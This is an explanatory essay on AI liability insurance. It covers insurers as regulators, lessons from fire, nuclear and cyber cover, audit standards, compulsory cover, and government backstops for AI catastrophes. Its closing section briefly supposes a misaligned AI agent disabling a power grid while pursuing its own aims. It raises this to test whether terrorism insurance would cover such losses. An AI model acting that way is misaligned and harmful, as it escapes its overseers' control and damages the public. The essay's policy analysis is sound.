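An insurer can refuse a careless client or charge it more. It can also make a precaution a condition of cover, check during the year that the client is still taking it, and study past claims to learn which precautions work. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) distinguishes seven such activities, including research and dealings with government regulators.

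Pricing can undo the moral hazard in the earlier chatbot example. The insured company cancelled a $3,000 checking service that cut the chance of an error from 6 per cent to 2 per cent, because the service saved it only $400 a year. The insurer would save $3,600. If the insurer passes on that saving as a discount, the company gains $1,000 a year by keeping the service. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company uses the service.

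In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than governments. Insurers collect detailed information about risk because they lose money if they misjudge it. Competition also stops them from demanding precautions that cost more than they save. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers can offer a choice where a government would impose one rule. A law requiring sprinklers makes every building owner install them, but if insurers offer a discount instead, the owners who can install sprinklers cheaply will do so and the rest will pay higher premiums for the extra risk.

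Insurers can also promote precautions that protect people other than the buyer. Lojack, a hidden transmitter, helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot see which cars have one, so it makes stealing any car riskier, whereas a visible alarm may only lead a thief to steal a different car. A driver gains nothing from protecting other people's cars, but an insurer that covers many of them does. Insurers often give a 20 per cent discount for Lojack.

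### Regulation or damage control?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz objected in 2022 that most of these efforts only repair harm that insurance itself causes. In the chatbot example, the discount brings the chance of an error back to 2 per cent, which is what it would have been without insurance. They call this damage control. The insurer would be regulating, in their sense, only if it got the chance below 2 per cent.

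They also doubt that insurers have enough reason to try. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises one of their arguments: if an insurer pays to find out how its clients can become safer, a competitor can offer those safer clients a lower premium without paying for the research. Abraham's doubts about safety are compatible with Abraham and Sharkey's optimistic forecast, because AI insurance could become a large and profitable business without making AI any safer.

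If companies would take too little care even without insurance, insurers can do more than offset the carelessness that insurance can encourage. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives several reasons to expect frontier developers to take too little care. They are racing for a market that may be worth trillions of dollars. Competitors share the benefits of each developer's safety research and would share the damage to the industry's reputation if one of them caused a disaster. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer responsible, which would then pay only part of the cost. Young companies also tend to be overconfident. Trout finished this research before joining AIUC.

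### How much did insurers achieve elsewhere?

Several technologies became much safer after insurers got involved, but the insurers' share of the credit varies.

Insurers have a good claim to some credit for electrical safety. In 1894 property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment and certify products. The UL mark became a test of insurability, and governments later wrote it into law, according to Trout and colleagues. CSIS describes how fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to draft model fire codes, which state and local governments usually adopt. It is hard to estimate how many fires these efforts prevented, because wiring, construction and firefighting improved over the same decades.

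It is less clear that insurers deserve credit for safer roads. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, funded its crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout says that such efforts contributed to a 90 per cent drop in deaths per mile over the 20th century. But about 18 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1925, about 5 in 1960 and 1.7 in 1997, so nearly four-fifths of the fall had happened by the time the institute was a year old. Its best-known ratings, from a frontal crash test, began only in 1995, 16 years after the government started publishing crash-test results. The ratings do identify safer cars. The institute says that drivers of cars it rates "good" are 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rates "poor".

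In anaesthesia, insurers mainly supplied information. From 1985 they let the American Society of Anesthesiologists study their files on closed malpractice claims. In a 1989 analysis of about 1,100 injuries, reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third. The Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that anaesthesia killed about one patient in 200,000 to 300,000, down from two in 10,000 in the early 1980s. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002 and put the rate at about one in 13,000. The society had also adopted monitoring standards in 1986, so doctors were already acting before the analysis appeared. The claims files still gave them enough cases of rare accidents to reveal a pattern, more than any single hospital had.

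Insurers supervise nuclear power most closely. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that sells liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 even though the plant's operator had liability cover. Afterwards, nuclear plant operators created their own inspection body and a jointly owned insurer. The insurer accepts only members of the inspection body and uses the body's findings to set premiums.

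Trout says critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But the inspection body relies mostly on peer pressure, while government regulators can revoke a plant's licence. The inspection body once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by leaking damaging information to the regulators. Without the threat of government action, insurers and operators might have achieved much less.

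A study of underground fuel tanks gives a cleaner measurement. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that leaks fell by more than 20 per cent after one American state closed a public fund that had paid for clean-ups, and tank owners turned to private insurance. Insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them. But Abraham and Schwarcz could still call the result damage control, because the study compared private insurance with a public fund that had ignored risk, and does not show how careful the owners would have been with no cover at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study in which drivers became 30 per cent safer when they let their insurer monitor them, but the same objection applies to it.

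### Did cyber insurers improve security?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss expanding cyber insurance. It hoped insurers would spread good security by rewarding it, as fire insurers reward sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly did not happen. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which can show that a company uses multifactor authentication but not that it does so everywhere. The attackers who hit UnitedHealth in 2024 got in through a remote-access portal without multifactor authentication, although company policy required it.

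In a 2019 paper, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found more variety in the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, and others considered a company's revenue or assets and its industry. The more sophisticated ones also adjusted the price for the company's answers about security. In 2021, Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham studied insurers' growing use of data and technology and concluded that its effect on insurers' behaviour was minimal and "largely symbolic".

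Insurers have also had trouble learning from claims. After a cyberattack, the lawyers they provide may not want investigators to record which safeguards the company had in place, because somebody suing the company could use the record in court. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that insurers then lack good evidence about which safeguards to require. Trout accepts this criticism and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

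After the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020, insurers began to insist on controls such as multifactor authentication. Some now scan clients' systems continuously, with help from the large cloud providers. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 97 per cent of organisations with a cyber policy said they had improved their defences to help their insurance position. Of those, about three-quarters said the improvements had enabled them to get cover, and two-thirds said they had got a better price. Sophos sells security products and the answers are self-reported, but the results suggest that better security does make a difference to insurers.

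The required controls work, but they protect a whole company less well than a single account. Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that multifactor authentication cut the risk of an account takeover by 99 per cent. In the same year the insurance group Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. It found that companies using multifactor authentication for all remote access, administrators and sensitive data were only about 30 per cent less likely to suffer a successful attack. An attacker who cannot get past the login may still get in through a software flaw or a careless supplier.

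It is harder to show that insurers reduced total losses. Very roughly, premiums and loss ratios imply that American insurers' claims rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to around $3 billion in 2022, although the number of policies barely changed. Premiums rose faster still, so insurers seem to have restored their profits mainly by charging more. Claims might have risen further without the new controls, but it is impossible to tell from the totals.

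### What an insurer gains from a precaution

Even an insurer with perfect information would ignore some worthwhile precautions. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million a year on a safeguard that halves a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. It would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm, ten times its cost. But an insurer whose policy has a $50 million limit would save only $250,000 a year in expected claims, so it could not offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard.

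The insurer could not easily require the safeguard either. The policy pays out an average of $500,000 a year, so the developer would rather drop the policy than spend $5 million on the safeguard to keep it.

The insurer's saving depends on the policy limit and on whether a court would hold the developer liable:

| Policy limit | Insurer's yearly saving if the developer is always liable | Saving if the developer is liable one time in five |
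|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $2 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $10 million |

When liability is certain, the safeguard is worth its cost to the insurer only if the policy limit exceeds $1 billion. If victims would win only one case in five, the limit must exceed $5 billion. OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million is below both thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, warns that insurance probably will not work without liability. A liability insurer has no reason to prevent harm that its client would never have to pay for.

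A developer's incentive to buy the safeguard also depends on its wealth. A developer with $20 billion could pay for the whole disaster, so it already has a good reason to buy the safeguard if it expects to be liable. One with $500 million would save at most $2.5 million of its own money by buying it, and might well decide not to. An insurer with $2 billion at stake could change that decision. Insurers can therefore help most when a developer could not pay for a disaster or underestimates its likelihood, but only if they sell much more cover than they do now.

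The problem is much smaller for most deployers. If a law firm's AI agent can cause a loss of at most $2 million and the policy limit is $5 million, the insurer would pay for nearly all the harm, so it would gain nearly all the benefit of preventing it. Insurers could make that firm safer even if they had no influence over the company that trained the model.

### Standards and verifiers

AIUC-1 is an attempt to do for AI agents what UL did for electrical equipment. To get a certificate, a company must show an auditor that it has controls in areas such as security, privacy and reliability. At least once a quarter, testers also try to make its agent fail. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 1.7-fold between quarterly tests, compared with eightfold between annual ones.

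Many companies probably still lack basic protection. In a 2025 IBM study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff, 13 per cent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those had no access controls for their AI systems. An insurer could require access controls without solving any hard problem in AI safety. The study is weaker evidence that access controls would prevent breaches, because many companies without a breach may also have lacked them.

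AIUC sells both the audits and the insurance. Trout and colleagues, who include several AIUC staff, recommend that insurers use such audits and consider an insurer's financial stake an advantage. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain sell checks on AI systems, few if any of them with national accreditation. A firm that approves a bad system does not usually pay for the damage, whereas an insurer does. This argument depends on how much of the loss the certifying company bears. If it passes most of the risk to other insurers, it earns money from every client it approves and loses little when one of them fails.

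CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organisations, which would check companies' AI systems against agreed standards. Insurers could then rely on the results without each hiring its own AI specialists. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark similarly proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators.

If companies choose and pay their own verifiers, however, the verifiers may compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, even though the US government had recognised the agencies. A licence is useful only if the government checks the verifiers' work and removes the careless ones, which requires some of the expertise it had hoped to leave to others.

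### Regulation by refusal

Insurers can also influence AI by declining to cover it. CSIS complains that insurers are doing this without telling companies how to regain cover. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, in Tech Policy Press, is more hopeful, and points out that multifactor authentication became common after insurers grew nervous about cyber risk.

An exclusion can make a company more careful by leaving it uninsured. The chatbot company, for example, would have a reason to buy its checking service again if its insurer excluded chatbot errors. This works only for losses the company can afford to pay. If the loss would bankrupt it, the exclusion does less to encourage care and leaves the victims without compensation.

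An insurer's refusal to cover a company matters most when the company cannot operate without insurance. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil. AI companies face no comparable general requirement, although large customers often ask suppliers for proof of insurance.

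Refusing to insure AI at all also discourages careful and careless uses alike. A hospital that gives up an AI tool because it cannot get insurance avoids the tool's mistakes but loses its benefits, and the tool is no safer. By contrast, when cyber insurers demanded security controls after 2020, a rejected company could install the missing ones and apply again.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares two versions of such a law. According to the paper, the worse version would require many developers and deployers to buy about $100 million of cover, but let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would meet the requirement through insurers they own (captives). Insurers would compete on price for the other companies, and would wait for claims to accumulate instead of studying the risk.

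Its preferred version would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover. The policy would have to include catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement with captives, which are insurers they own themselves. A $2 billion limit would give an insurer reason to want the $5 million safeguard if the developer were certain to be held liable, but not if victims would win only one case in five.

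Insurers might refuse to sell so much. From conversations with them, Trout expects that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. Trout expects the market to fail for limits well above $500 million. Developers would then have to stop work for lack of a policy, unless they formed their own insurer or the government made existing insurers share the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could instead require developers to have a minimum amount of catastrophe-bond cover as a condition of a licence.

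Experience with other kinds of insurance somewhat supports concentrating on large risks. Studies cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggest that insurance against catastrophic pollution makes companies more careful, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes makes them less careful. Insurers may be more attentive when one client could cost them a great deal. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

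Compulsory workplace insurance is a more encouraging example. In the early 20th century, American states required employers to pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and to carry insurance. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though new technology also contributed. However, a 2004 study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

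A single insurer for all frontier developers could spread the cost of safety research across the industry and keep the benefit among its own clients. But it might also have an incentive to hold standards down. Under negligence law, courts often compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. If the insurer paid for a better safety method and one client adopted it, the other clients could look negligent for not using it. Liability regardless of fault would remove that incentive.

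### Early coordination or rules set in advance?

Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers can avoid the slow start of cyber insurance if they cooperate early. They want insurers to pool reports of incidents and near misses, support common technical standards and fund research into failures that could affect many clients. One insurer has little reason to pay for these things alone, because its competitors would benefit too. Insurers have shared such costs before, through UL and the crash-test institute. But cyber insurers had the same opportunity and tightened their requirements only after heavy losses.

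Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat that history. Brokers and clients will press for quick, undemanding assessments, and an insurer that asks for more may lose business. AI systems are also harder to assess than ordinary computer networks, and there is less agreement about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide.

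They conclude that "only ex ante regulation", meaning rules set before any harm occurs, is likely to greatly change how companies test and protect AI. They want regulators to start requiring audits, tests and reports of harm now. They concede that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers. But unlike an insurer, a regulator can bind a developer that would rather go without insurance. It can also weigh the full $50 million benefit of the safeguard in the example, whereas an insurer with a low limit would count only $250,000.

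Trout answers that even crude premiums would do some good. Suppose an insurer charges 1 per cent of revenue. A developer whose revenue grows from $1 billion to $2 billion pays $20 million instead of $10 million, so it has some reason to expand more slowly. But a developer that spends $5 million on safety pays the same premium as one with equal revenue that spends nothing. Crude premiums may therefore slow a race between developers without rewarding the more careful ones.

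Both sides want governments to make companies disclose more. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California's first data-breach law, and Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay partly on the hope that insurers would collect the data. Schwarcz, Wolff and Trout all welcomed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires large developers to report their safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, so any effect on developers' behavior will probably come from the information it produces. Insurers could also use that information to set premiums.

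## Who pays for AI catastrophes that private insurers will not cover?

Without a scheme arranged in advance, victims of an AI catastrophe could recover no more than the responsible company's assets and insurance, unless a government stepped in afterwards. Governments already have schemes to cover losses from terrorism and nuclear accidents, and several proposals would adapt them to AI. These would spread the cost or give developers more reason to take care, but they would not make the chance of a catastrophe much easier to estimate.

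### Without a plan

Suppose an AI system causes $30 billion of damage, and its developer has $5 billion in assets and $300 million of liability cover. Even if every claim succeeded, victims would recover at most 18 cents on the dollar. They would probably get less, because customers and investors would leave the developer while the lawsuits continued.

If private insurers did not cover an AI catastrophe, voters would expect the government to help. Eleven days after the attacks of September 2001, the United States created a fund that eventually paid about $7 billion to the injured and to victims' families. The same law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover. The government had not charged the airlines in advance for this protection. Trout and colleagues call the state the "de facto insurer of last resort" because it cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster.

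A lack of insurance can also harm businesses that the disaster did not damage. Before September 2001, commercial property and liability policies generally did not exclude terrorism. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Companies could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans, which grounded aircraft and halted major construction projects.

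Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for loss of life and property. Most of the rest was lost economic activity, which they attribute mainly to public fear. They do not estimate how much the missing insurance added to the loss. They worry that a similar freeze could follow if insurers rush to exclude AI after a catastrophe.

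### Terrorism programmes

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires American insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial clients, who may decline it. In return, the government pays part of the largest losses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, it pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack that caused more than $5 million in losses and the year's total losses from such attacks exceed $200 million. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that. Once total insured losses pass $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers owe anything more.

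For example, an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums and $1.2 billion of terrorism claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government would pay the other $800 million.

Insurers pay no premium for this federal cover, but the government can recover its money later. If the industry's losses stay below a set amount ($42.7 billion in 2022), the Treasury must use surcharges on commercial policies to collect 140 per cent of what it paid (Congressional Research Service, *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, 2022). In the example, that would be $1.12 billion, and companies with no connection to the attack would pay most of it. After a larger disaster, taxpayers might bear some of the cost.

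Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that no attack has triggered the programme. Congress meant it to last three years but has kept renewing it, with one 12-day lapse that ended in January 2015. It now runs to the end of 2027. The Senate voted in September 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the House agreed on 8 December, so the extension needs only President Trump's signature (Hemenway (2026), in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

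Congress also made the programme less generous in its 2015 renewal, which gradually cut the government's share from 85 to 80 per cent and doubled the loss needed to trigger government support, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the market for terrorism cover nevertheless remained stable. A government can therefore withdraw part of its support once private insurers are willing to carry more of the risk.

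Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market. Insurers own Pool Re and pay premiums into its fund. If the fund runs out, the government lends it the money to pay claims, and Pool Re pays the government for that guarantee. In 2018 Pool Re extended its cover to physical damage from cyberterrorism.

### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, by Trout and colleagues' rounded figures. The operators of all the country's reactors together pay about the next $13 billion, whichever plant had the accident. The government collects this money from them only after an accident, in yearly instalments.

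The Act limits the total liability for an accident to the first two layers. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but for damage above the limit, the Act only commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". The Act sets aside no money for this and gives victims no automatic right to a federal payment.

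The layers would cover less than half of a $30 billion accident:

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | 2% |
| All reactor operators | $13 billion | 43% |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $16.5 billion | 55% |

The second layer rises with inflation, so it may now be a few billion dollars larger, but close to half the loss would still be unpaid. Victims could not sue the operator for the rest, even if it could afford to pay. The second layer has never been needed, even for the Three Mile Island accident, which cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

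### Why there is no cyber backstop

The US terrorism insurance programme covers a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism. That leaves out ordinary ransomware, whose operators want money, and accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants a separate programme for cyber losses. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment it sent to the Treasury, proposes that the government start paying when industry-wide losses from an event pass a threshold, regardless of who caused the event. Insurers would bear the first part of the loss and a percentage of the rest. The government would cap its own share, recover its payments through later surcharges, and require insurers to share anonymised incident data.

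FDD asked the Treasury to recommend this to Congress in the Treasury's June 2026 report. In that report, the Treasury said it was still monitoring the cyber market and that the organisations it had consulted were split. Some wanted a separate programme, while the state regulators' association and two insurance trade groups saw less need for one. The regulators pointed out that cyber cover had not become widely unavailable, as terrorism cover had after September 2001. Pool Re and the American terrorism programme were both set up after the supply of insurance collapsed, whereas cyber insurers have been cutting prices.

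A cyber backstop might also achieve less than FDD hopes. FDD blames accumulation risk for the gap between about $3 billion of US claims in 2023 and the $57 billion to $109 billion that the White House estimated malicious cyber activity cost the economy in 2016. But falling prices have not attracted many new buyers, so cheaper reinsurance might not either.

Another difficulty is deciding which losses to include. The broker Aon told the Treasury that the hardest cyber losses to insure come from widespread infrastructure failure and state-backed attacks serious enough to impair a country. Insurers often exclude these losses, and FDD's programme would cover only risks that insurers already accept. Including them would require insurers to sell cover for events they consider impossible to model. FDD would prefer the government to insure cyberwar directly or pay for the damage afterwards.

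### A mutual insurer for developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could jointly own a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that would cover each of them against catastrophe. Members would share the cost of safety research, and they would have a reason to monitor each other because they would also share the cost of a disaster.

The main weakness of an industry pool for AI is its small number of members. The nuclear industry can divide $13 billion among roughly 95 reactors, at about $137 million each, but five AI developers would have to pay $2.6 billion each to raise the same amount. A disaster at one developer could also cut the income and share prices of the others just when they had to contribute.

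Leung and colleagues expect mutual pools to appear before AI catastrophe bonds, with a government backstop last. They think pools are more likely among businesses that use AI in similar ways. Members could keep small losses within the pool and buy reinsurance for large ones.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for some cyber risk, could bring in money from investors. But investors have to put up the full amount of cover in advance, which makes the bonds expensive. Trout and colleagues say the bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover.

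An AI bond would also need a trigger for payment. A bond for hurricanes can use wind speed, but Leung and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for AI. If the bond paid when a provider withdrew a model, it might pay after a harmless withdrawal and fail to pay for a disaster in which the model kept running.

Some supporters hope that bond prices would show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Investors also like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI disaster might. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns since ChatGPT's launch on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

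### Changing who is liable

Strict liability would make a developer pay for certain harms even if it had taken reasonable care. This would remove one of the guesses an insurer has to make. In the earlier misuse example, the insurer multiplied three guesses and expected to pay $120,000 a year. The last guess was a 20 per cent chance that a court would find the developer liable. The highest plausible estimate of the yearly payout was 729 times the lowest.

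If strict liability made the last step certain, the expected payout would rise to $600,000, but the highest figure would be only 81 times the lowest. The insurer would have a better idea of what to charge, and the developer would pay more. An exclusive liability rule, which lets victims sue only one designated company in the supply chain, would reduce the uncertainty further.

Shared liability would make other developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. Victims would recover more, and developers would have a reason to object to a reckless competitor. But if insurers covered these payments, one disaster would produce claims on every developer's policy.

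The law professor Gabriel Weil, one of Trout's co-authors, would expand punitive damages to cover near misses. Suppose a developer with $20 billion takes a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $20 million of it. If the same carelessness has a 10 per cent chance of first causing a small accident, a court could award $9.8 billion in punitive damages after that accident. On average, this would cover the remaining $980 million of expected harm, and the developer could afford to pay it.

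A court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, which insurers cannot do reliably either. Several American states also forbid insurance against punitive damages. Other scholars would limit or ban punitive damages to make liability easier to insure, and Trout and colleagues note that experts disagree about which approach would be better for society.

### A staged federal backstop

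CSIS proposes that companies pay their own share of the loss first, an industry-funded pool pays next, and the government pays only once both are exhausted. It cites Trout and colleagues for rough figures of about $500 million for the companies' share and the low tens of billions for the pool. But the $500 million figure comes from nuclear power, and Trout and colleagues call the proportions in their AI diagram illustrative.

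CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but wait for better data on AI losses before setting its size. The law would have to define which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies it. Otherwise, CSIS warns, the programme could spend its first decade in litigation over what triggers it, as Merck and its insurers did for years over the war exclusion. But waiting may not make the size much easier to set, because records of deleted databases and false refunds will help little in estimating the chance of a $30 billion disaster.

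The proposals affect the six insurability criteria differently:

| Proposal | Relaxes | Leaves untouched | Could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual insurer** | Affordable premium; partly moral hazard | Chance occurrence, assessable probability, independence, maximum loss | – |
| **Catastrophe bonds** | Maximum loss, up to the size of the bond | Chance occurrence, assessable probability, independence, affordable premium, moral hazard | – |
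| **Strict liability** | Assessable probability (the legal part); moral hazard | Chance occurrence, independence, maximum loss | Affordable premium |
| **Shared liability** | Partly moral hazard | Chance occurrence, assessable probability, maximum loss, affordable premium | Independence |
| **Punitive damages for near misses** | Moral hazard | Chance occurrence, independence, maximum loss | Assessable probability, affordable premium |
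| **Federal backstop** | Maximum loss, affordable premium | Chance occurrence, assessable probability, independence | Moral hazard |

### Would a backstop subsidise risk?

The main objection to a backstop is that companies take more risk when taxpayers bear the worst losses. Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism insurance programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe triggered it, but the promise alone could make developers less careful.

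The size of the subsidy depends on what the cover would otherwise cost. Suppose the government covers the top $16.5 billion of a $30 billion loss that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year. The expected cost to taxpayers is $16.5 million a year. Private investors who wanted 8 per cent a year for putting up the same money would charge $1.3 billion a year. The government can charge far less because it can borrow after a disaster instead of keeping the money ready. An annual fee of $50 million would more than cover the expected cost. But if the true chance were one in 100, the expected cost would be $165 million a year and the fee would be too low.

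Supporters reply that taxpayers already bear this risk and get nothing for it. Trout and colleagues argue that if the government committed in advance to covering these losses, it could charge premiums and require security measures and disclosure. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce. They point out that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest profit.

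This reply is persuasive only if the government sets such terms. Congress has repeatedly renewed the terrorism programme without charging insurers in advance. A flat fee, like a flat premium, would also do little to reward careful developers.

However, the government could provide a backstop without protecting the developer. It could pay victims promptly and then recover the money from the developer until the developer's assets ran out. Price-Anderson instead caps what the operator owes.

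### Accidents, attacks and misalignment

The American terrorism programme suits AI misuse better than misalignment. An act qualifies only if "an individual or individuals" committed it to coerce the public or the government. A terrorist attack that used an AI model to disable a power grid could qualify. If a misaligned agent disabled the same grid while pursuing some other aim, the Treasury probably could not certify the event, and insurers would receive no federal money for the same damage. Investigators might also need months to determine whether a terrorist or a misaligned agent was responsible.

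Price-Anderson avoids this problem because it covers the consequences of a nuclear accident or sabotage, and excludes only acts of war. But the rest of the scheme fits AI less well. The government licenses every reactor, and a meltdown at one plant does not normally cause a meltdown at another. By contrast, thousands of companies can run the same AI model, and some models are free for anyone to download. The developer responsible might be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to identify. Copies of the system might still be causing damage when the first claims arrive.

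FDD's proposed trigger for cyber losses would suit misalignment better, since it depends on the industry's total losses rather than anyone's intent. A law for AI would still have to define how much an AI system must contribute to a loss for the loss to qualify, which is already disputed under the new AI exclusions. It would also need a cap, and a loss of control could cause losses above any cap a government could afford. For losses on that scale, the safety conditions attached to a backstop would matter more than its payouts.
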